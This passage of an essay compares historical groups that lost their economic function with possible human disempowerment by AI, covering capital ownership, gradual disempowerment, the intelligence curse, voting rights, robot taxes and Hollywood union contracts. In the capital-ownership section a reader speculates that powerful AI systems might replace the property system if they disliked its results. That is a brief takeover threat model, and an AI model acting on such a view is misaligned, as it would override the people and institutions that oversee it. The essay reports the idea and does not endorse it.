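The samurai revolted within months of the compulsory conversion, and the Qing fell six years after the examinations ended, so both fit. The weavers fit less well, because their pay had been falling for about twenty years when they revolted in 1826, though a severe slump had just made things suddenly worse. Many also joined the Chartists more than a decade later. A range of four to nine years is also wide enough to include many revolts that had other causes.

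### Tocqueville and Schumpeter against the cases

Tocqueville argued that people come to hate a group that keeps its privileges after it stops doing the work that justified them. China after 1905 supports this, since protests increased most where the gentry still collected local taxes but had lost the best prospects of promotion.

Britain's peers are a counterexample to Tocqueville's thesis. They kept titles, land and many seats for a century after they had stopped governing, and nobody revolted. But most people paid them nothing directly, unlike French peasants and Irish tenants. The thesis holds up better if it is limited to privileges that people pay for directly. That would also help explain why buyouts were fairly safe politically, since they moved the cost to taxpayers or shipping customers.

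Schumpeter argued that when a group's function becomes less important, its standing declines after a delay, unless the group finds another function of equal importance. His argument explains changes in political power reasonably well. British landowners lost control of Parliament once others could do their work, and educated samurai kept much of their influence by becoming officials. The argument explains wealth poorly, since British peers were still rich long after they had stopped governing. It also doesn't fit the German masters, who gained legal protection while factories were taking over much of their production. Black Southerners are the hardest case for it to explain, because they gained the vote in the same years that planters stopped needing their labour.

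### What happened to America's telephone operators

The eight cases often combine displaced workers with the young people who would otherwise have entered the same work. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, separated these groups for American telephone operators, the women who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for American women. By 1940 AT&T had replaced most local operators with dial equipment in over half of the national network, one city at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

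Feigenbaum and Gross used these differences in timing across 2,845 towns and cities with populations of up to 100,000, of which 261 had switched by 1940. To study later cohorts, they compared the jobs of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group that AT&T mostly hired, before and after the switch. To study existing operators, they had to find the same women in the next census, ten years later. Many had married and changed their names by then, so the researchers traced them through family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch. They then matched each operator with similar working women from her own neighbourhood, and compared cities that had switched with cities that had not.

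Ten years after a city switched, its existing operators were about 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators than those elsewhere, a difference of about a third. The gap would have been larger if many of the women had not left work anyway as they aged. Operators over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Those still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. The operators had no leverage comparable to the dockworkers', because company unions had replaced their independent ones in the early 1920s.

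Younger women did much better. The number working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as a city switched, but the share of young women with a job hardly changed. Among those in work, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points. Restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and secretarial work by 0.5, and small increases in beauty parlours and office-machine work offset nearly all the rest of the fall. Much of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as a sign that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

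The recovery is less certain than the loss. About 0.7 per cent of young women in the group had held operator jobs, and the margin of error on total employment is about 0.8 points either way, so the figures cannot firmly rule out that none of the jobs were replaced. The wage data are too imprecise to rule out a 10 per cent change. Teenagers also moved towards lower-paid work, especially in restaurants, and the recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression.

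Even with these doubts, the study supports what the weavers' history could only suggest, that a local economy can recover while the people who lost their jobs do not. It also helps explain why the next generation of sharecroppers' families had a harder time. Young women in a town with a new telephone exchange could apply to offices and restaurants that were hiring people like them, while Black migrants who reached Detroit in the 1950s had far fewer openings nearby.

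### The limits of eight cases

Five explanations that can each be true or false make 32 possible combinations, and there are only eight cases. A reader could therefore find a rule that fits all eight but fails on a new one. The cases are also not fully independent. Chinese officials abolished the examinations partly because they admired Japan's schools, and Prussia opened its trades after losing to France, which had already opened its own.

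Redundancy was also often a political decision, which biases the comparison. The Qing court chose to stop examining scholars, and the Meiji government chose conscripts over samurai. Groups with enough leverage can sometimes prevent such a decision, and those that do never become redundant, so they are missing from the table. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, for example, have so far kept fully automated terminals out of their ports. The eight cases therefore probably understate how much leverage helps.

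Missing records are another problem. A great many women who spun cotton at home lost their work to machines a generation before the weavers did. Some became weavers, but historians know far less about the rest, whose job losses prompted no famous riots or parliamentary committee of their own.

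## How far these cases apply to AI

Each of the eight groups lost its function while most other people kept theirs. AI that could do nearly every job would take away almost everyone's function within a fairly short time. Optimists expect people to live on what they own, use their votes to claim a share of the wealth, or find new kinds of work. The historical cases help to judge all three hopes, although no case matches AI closely.

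### Would owning capital keep people in control?

If AI did all the work and people owned all the land, companies and computers, humanity would live off its property, much like the landed aristocracy. The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that ownership would keep people in control for long. He points out that European landowners began the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power. Within a century or two they had lost their dominance, in many countries without a revolution.

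His explanation starts with a change in what counted as capital, which before industry was mostly farmland. Factories, mines and railways then earned far more than land did, and a man who borrowed enough to open one mill could reinvest the profits until he was richer than a lord. Landowners could in theory have bought a share of everything new, as an index fund does with large companies today, but much of the growth came from new firms that needed little outside money. Landlords also could not tell what a factory on their land would earn, so its owner kept most of the gain, whereas they knew what a field would yield and could charge a tenant farmer nearly all of the surplus.

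Millidge adds that owners often have little control over what they own. Shareholders, for example, know less than managers about how a company works, and AI managers might also work too fast for any shareholder to follow. People could remain the legal owners long after they stopped making decisions.

Even small losses would add up. If human owners lose 1 per cent of their share of all capital in each round of investment, the share they still hold after n rounds is:

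share = 0.99ⁿ

They would fall to half after about 69 rounds and to a tenth after about 229. Millidge expects the real losses to be much larger, since he thinks established owners probably capture less than half of new value even today.

The result depends on what the 1 per cent applies to. If owners lose 1 per cent of the growth on their capital, rather than 1 per cent of the capital itself, their share falls by only half a per cent each time the economy doubles. It would take about 138 doublings to halve, which is far more growth than any economy could have. If they lose half of the growth, their share falls below half its original level after three doublings. So the argument requires newcomers to take a large part of the new wealth, because compounding a small loss is not enough. Owners who spent some of their income instead of reinvesting it would fall behind faster.

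The history of Britain's peers supports Millidge's argument about political power better than the one about wealth. The peers lost their veto in 1911, and owning a great deal of capital did little to preserve their political power. But probate records show no serious fall in their average wealth until the Second World War, and the average peer stayed rich even then. Millidge expects the opposite order for humanity, which would lose economic power fairly quickly and keep political power longer.

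The peers also had an advantage that people might lack with AI. The industrialists who overtook them also wanted secure property, and many wanted titles, so they had no reason to abolish the laws that protected the peers. One reader of Millidge's essay objected that very powerful AI systems might replace the property system if they disliked its results.

Another reader was more hopeful and argued that the comparison with the aristocracy would no longer hold if engineers could make AI systems reliably pursue their owners' aims, which researchers call alignment. It would be as if a fixed share of all the industrialists and workers in Victorian Britain had devoted themselves to enriching dukes. Owners would have little to fear from managers who knew more than they did. Millidge's forecast therefore depends on both economics and whether alignment succeeds.

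The comparison with the aristocracy also treats humanity as a single owner. Most people own little capital compared with what they earn from work, so if work disappeared they would be closer to the handloom weavers than to the aristocrats. The comparison is useful only for people who already have substantial property, or for societies that find a way to spread it.

Millidge accepts that a peaceful relative decline could be pleasant. A lord's descendant with a country house and modern medicine probably lives better than the lord did. If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's share of it fell to a tenth, they would still be ten times richer. A third reader went further and argued that AI systems might deserve a share of the future as human children do, in which case people should not mind losing ground to them. A sceptic answered that this is no assurance that the new owners would care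 about people in return. The peers could lose power safely because the law also protected people without power.

### Gradual disempowerment

Those laws might not last if governments no longer needed their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system plotted against them. People influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

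The economic argument is that as firms replace workers with AI, people have less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what people want. Labour receives about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. On this view, a company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't. Young people and employers also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes workers even easier to replace.

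In culture, AI systems would increasingly write the stories, select the news and keep people company. Harmful ideologies have always needed enough human followers to sustain them, which has limited how much they could harm those followers. A movement that spread mainly among AI systems would not have that limit.

Governments would get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from citizens' work. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated surveillance and weapons could make their consent unnecessary. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft laws and even explain what the law was.

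Kulveit and colleagues do not expect the economy, culture and the state to keep one another in check. For example, if a government taxed AI and paid everyone an income, it would make up for lost wages but leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people live well but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford enough land, energy or food because machines can use these more profitably.

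### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, worry more about the people and organisations that control AI. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff, then cut more senior jobs, until a few executives direct many AI systems. They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because those people produce taxes and profits, and because they can threaten the powerful with votes or revolt. AI would remove the first reason and weaken the second.

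Drago and Laine draw on the theory of the rentier state but think AI would have a stronger effect than oil. Oil can run out, which gives a country's rulers some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If AI pushed corporate taxes to such levels elsewhere, they would take it as a sign that the "intelligence curse" had begun.

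Norway is an awkward example to use as a warning, since it is one of the best-governed countries in the world. Drago and Laine attribute this to the strong democracy it had before it found oil. They also discuss Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, found that autocrats with oil money built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt.

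Drago and Laine do not think people could rely on threats of revolt in future. A ruler can take back a concession once the danger has passed, which is known as the commitment problem, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could stop a revolt before it started. The second objection is a forecast about weapons, and it matters more because the Omani example would no longer apply if nobody could threaten the ruler.

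### Soldiers and the vote

The history of armies is one test of the idea that governments share power with people they need. Drago and Laine write that bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could fight with it, whereas iron later armed large numbers of infantry and spread power more widely. On modern democracy, von Knebel (2026) similarly argues in *Tearing at the Seams?* that rulers extended the vote partly because they needed willing soldiers and educated workers, and that automation could make both unnecessary.

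Mass armies are fairly recent. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army of a million men would have starved because nobody could carry enough food to it. From 1859, when France first used railways on a large scale in war, armies grew until some countries could put 10 per cent of their people in uniform. Armies shrank after about 1970, as precision weapons let countries hit distant targets with fewer soldiers.

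The best evidence that military service won people the vote comes from *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018). *The Martial Origins of Democracy* estimates the chance that a government would extend the vote in any one year, using 1,371 observations that each cover one country in one year before all its men could vote. In 47 of these, the government extended the vote to more men on grounds of class.

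| | At war | At peace |
|---|---|---|
| With conscription | 11.9% | 2.3% |
| Without conscription | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |

Conscription seems to have helped extend the vote only when men were risking their lives. It did not make governments more likely to give women the vote, which makes sense if the vote was a reward for service, since hardly any country conscripted women. But the estimates rest on only 47 extensions of the vote, and a government at war also needs more taxes and factory workers, which could explain some of the extensions.

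Von Knebel cites this study to support his argument, but its other results help his argument less. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and democratic reforms other than the vote, and found that democracies with conscript armies were no less likely to suffer a coup or collapse into dictatorship. If conscription did not protect democracy, ending it should not do democracy much harm.

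Rulers may also have shared power because they feared revolt. Von Knebel thinks this was probably not the main reason, partly because countries where many people own guns are not especially democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the danger of revolution, which has often come from strikes, crowds and mutinies. Aidt and Jensen used a better measure in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, a study of Europe between 1820 and 1938. They reasoned that a revolution in a neighbouring country would frighten a government at home. They found strong evidence that such revolutions led to wider voting rights, and weaker evidence that war did. If Drago and Laine are right that AI could make revolt nearly impossible, this finding gives less reason to hope that rights would survive automation.

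The end of conscription is a more encouraging case, because four democracies stopped calling men up without taking away their vote. Britain abolished conscription in 1960, according to the German broadcaster DW. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and Germany in 2011, according to VOA's *Germany Ends Its Military Draft* (2011). *The End Of The Draft*, a post on the blog Outside the Beltway, reports that France ended its draft in 2001, and that the share of countries without conscription rose from 20 per cent in 1970 to nearly 55 per cent in 2009.

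That is a real test of whether rights disappear when the need for soldiers falls, but it covers only part of the question. These governments still needed taxpayers and workers, and the soldiers in their smaller armies could still refuse orders. The governments could also decide later that they needed more soldiers. Forces News reports that a US rule proposed in April 2026 would automatically register young men for a possible draft.

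Black Southerners' experience also shows that a group's political rights do not simply track the economic need for its labour. Most Black men in the South lost the vote while planters depended heavily on their labour, and Black Southerners won it back as that dependence was ending. But they had allies elsewhere in the country, which still needed most of its people to work.

Voting rights therefore seem able to outlast governments' reasons for granting them, at least for several decades in established democracies. In Kuwait, where institutions are weaker and the emir can pay for his government without taxing citizens, he has easily closed parliament. No country has yet tried to remain a democracy when it no longer needed its people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

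### Would new work appear?

Many economists doubt that society will reach that point, because new technology has repeatedly created work as well as destroying it. Machine spinning created a shortage of weavers, cotton mills employed more people than handlooms ever had, and young American women found office and restaurant jobs after dial telephones replaced operators. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, describes AI as another case of "creative destruction", Schumpeter's term for new industries replacing old ones. He compares it to electricity, which mostly benefited the industries that used power rather than those that supplied it. He also expects many workers to lose out to other workers who use AI well, rather than to AI itself.

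These comparisons show that AI could create a lot of new activity, but not that people would do it. Zeytoon-Nejad himself describes AI as "synthetic labor" that can replace mental work, which electricity never did. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving, washing clothes or doing arithmetic, and left people with everything else. A calculator still needed someone who knew which sum to do. An AI system can increasingly do the sum and decide when it is useful, so it might also take the new jobs it helps create.

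In economic models, automation's effect on wages depends heavily on the tasks that remain for people. Drago and Laine cite a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as machines become able to do everything. In another version, the share of work that only people can do falls sharply and then levels off, so wages drop at first but later recover. The weavers' grandchildren lived in something like the second scenario, but nobody knows yet which one AI will bring.

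Even if machines were better at every task, employers might still hire people for the work where the machines' advantage was smallest, but competition could push pay below what it costs to live. Drago and Laine refer to an argument by the researcher Matthew Barnett that people need food and housing, which sets a minimum on the wage they can accept, while the cost of running AI has no such minimum.

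Some customers will also want a person, as parents may prefer human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that somebody still has to pay for the school, and a government that does not need educated workers has less reason to. This seems too pessimistic for a democracy, where parents can vote for school funding even if the government expects little economic return. But their point does mean that many of the jobs people would most like to keep depend on political power as well as demand.

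So far, employers still want a great deal of human work. Labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60 per cent for more than a century, and American unemployment was still low in late 2026. The early signs of trouble are among people starting their careers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite research suggesting that AI has hurt the job prospects of young workers in the most exposed occupations, while experienced workers have hardly been affected. Drago and Laine predicted this, since a company can stop recruiting more easily than it can dismiss people. Some recent graduates are now in a position a little like that of China's examination candidates in 1905, having spent years preparing for a career that has become harder to enter.

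### How AI would differ from the earlier cases

The earlier groups mostly gave way to other people, or to machines that other people operated. Salaried officials replaced aristocrats, conscripts replaced samurai, and mill hands minded the power looms. These newcomers needed food, schools and protection from theft, so a society that served them also served many of the people they had displaced. AI systems need electricity and computer chips, which gives a government or company that relies on them much less reason to maintain the things people need. But current AI systems do not draw wages or vote, whereas conscripts and officials wanted pay and, in time, political power. If AI systems stay under human control, there could be far more wealth available to compensate the people they replace.

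Children could also change occupation. Samurai sons became civil servants, and weavers' daughters went into the mills. These changes make the long-run outcomes look tolerable, but they would help little if AI could do the next occupation as well. Most of the bargains in the eight cases made no provision for the next generation because nobody thought it necessary. An agreement about AI would have to cover people who have never held a job, including those not yet born.

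In the historical cases, most people's work was still needed, and people with secure work often helped those without it. American taxpayers rescued the coal miners' pensions, and Northern voters supported civil rights in the South. If nearly everyone lost their work, there would be few secure workers left to help. But the displaced would then be a majority of the electorate, which the weavers and the samurai never were, so they could vote for compensation without relying on others' sympathy.

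That advantage depends on people losing their jobs at about the same time. If AI replaces translators one year and accountants three years later, each group will be a minority when it asks for help, and workers in other jobs may still feel safe. Drago and Laine forecast that junior staff will go first, which suggests that the first people to lose their jobs would be young, with few savings and little influence at work.

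### What unions are asking for now

Some workers are bargaining over AI while employers still need them. Film and television unions have gone further than most, partly because writers and actors shut down much of Hollywood in 2023. None of these unions struck in 2026. Writers approved a new contract in April by 4,282 votes to 456, according to their union (WGA, 2026). Actors approved theirs in June with 91 per cent in favour (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026), although Dalton put turnout at only about 19 per cent (*Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026).

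The writers kept the AI protections they had won in 2023, including a rule that companies cannot require them to use AI. According to the WGA summary, the main addition is that a company must notify the union in writing if it licenses writers' scripts, or the films and programmes based on them, to train a commercial AI system that generates new material. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. This gives writers useful information but does not guarantee them payment or let them refuse the licence.

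The actors were mainly worried about synthetic performers, characters that AI generates from scratch rather than by copying a particular actor. Under the new contract, producers state that they "do not intend" to use one in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value" to the production, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. The studios have agreed to a principle that strongly favours human performances, but a statement of intent with an exception for valuable uses still leaves them plenty of opportunity to use synthetic performers. Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026) adds that minimum pay will rise by 3 per cent a year until June 2030.

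A separate agreement for advertisements uses prices instead. SAG-AFTRA says that advertisers need an actor's consent to make a digital replica or to use the actor's data to train AI. If they use the replica to generate a performance, they must pay one and a half times the normal session fee, plus the usual charges for showing the advertisement. This extra fee helps only actors whom advertisers want to copy. Other terms are meant to ensure that synthetic performers have no cost advantage over human ones, which would give advertisers covered by the contract much less reason to switch.

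The studios asked for four-year contracts, instead of the usual three-year ones, to make the industry more stable. Directors also accepted a four-year term (Ray, 2026, *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump*). The writers' and actors' contracts both expire in 2030, as do the East Coast dockworkers' limits on port automation. Unlike the Pacific dockworkers, who sold their working rules in 1960, the Hollywood unions have kept their right to object to AI, but they have put off their next chance to strike over it until AI has had four more years to advance.

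Most workers have no such agreement. Actors can bargain because producers need their faces and voices, and because the law gives actors some control over how both are used. An office worker whose emails and reports help train an AI system usually has no comparable claim.

### Taxes and public shares

A tax on AI could reach people whom no union represents. Governments may need one simply to pay their bills, because they rely heavily on taxing work. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise this way:

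maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ [1 + ε(1 − α)]

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work people give up when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the limit is about 46 per cent of GDP when capital receives 40 per cent of income, and below 10 per cent when capital receives 90 per cent.

Economists have proposed several "robot taxes" in response. Governments could raise taxes on company profits or capital gains, charge firms that automate and lay people off, stop them from deducting the cost of automation, or tax the computing power behind AI. Irwin and colleagues prefer a tax on tokens, the fragments of text AI companies usually use to measure and bill for their services. At a 10 per cent rate, a company would pay 10 cents on every dollar of tokens it sold. Cloud computing companies would check the figures. The revenue would go to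 the country where the customer used the AI, so countries without AI companies would also get some.

Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so an AI service that one business sells to another would be exempt. The exemption avoids discouraging investment, but it could leave out much of the AI that replaces workers, such as AI that a bank uses in place of clerks. They consider the tax easy to audit but list unsolved problems, including how to tax companies that run models on their own machines.

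Drago and Laine object that a country that taxed AI heavily to pay for a basic income might lose business to countries that did not. Kulveit and colleagues support taxing AI revenue to help people, but they think such measures need international agreement and would probably only buy time. They worry more that people would come to depend on the state, a concern that applies to any payment a later government can cancel.

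The public could also own part of the AI companies, directly or through a fund like Norway's. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. A fund that took a small stake in every new company would also avoid the problem Millidge describes, in which owners of old capital miss out on the new. But a fund's safety depends on the institutions that control it. Norwegians can vote out the politicians who manage theirs, whereas Kuwaitis currently have no elected assembly to oversee their country's savings.

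Voluntary promises to share the profits have not lasted well. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns so that any profits above the cap would benefit the public. In April 2025 Drago and Laine noted that the company was restructuring to remove the cap, and it finished that October. The public had no way to hold the company to the original terms.

Shares that people hold in their own names would be harder to cancel, especially if banks and pension funds also held such shares, as Japan's new banks held the samurai bonds. Some people would sell theirs early, at low prices, unless the law prevented it.
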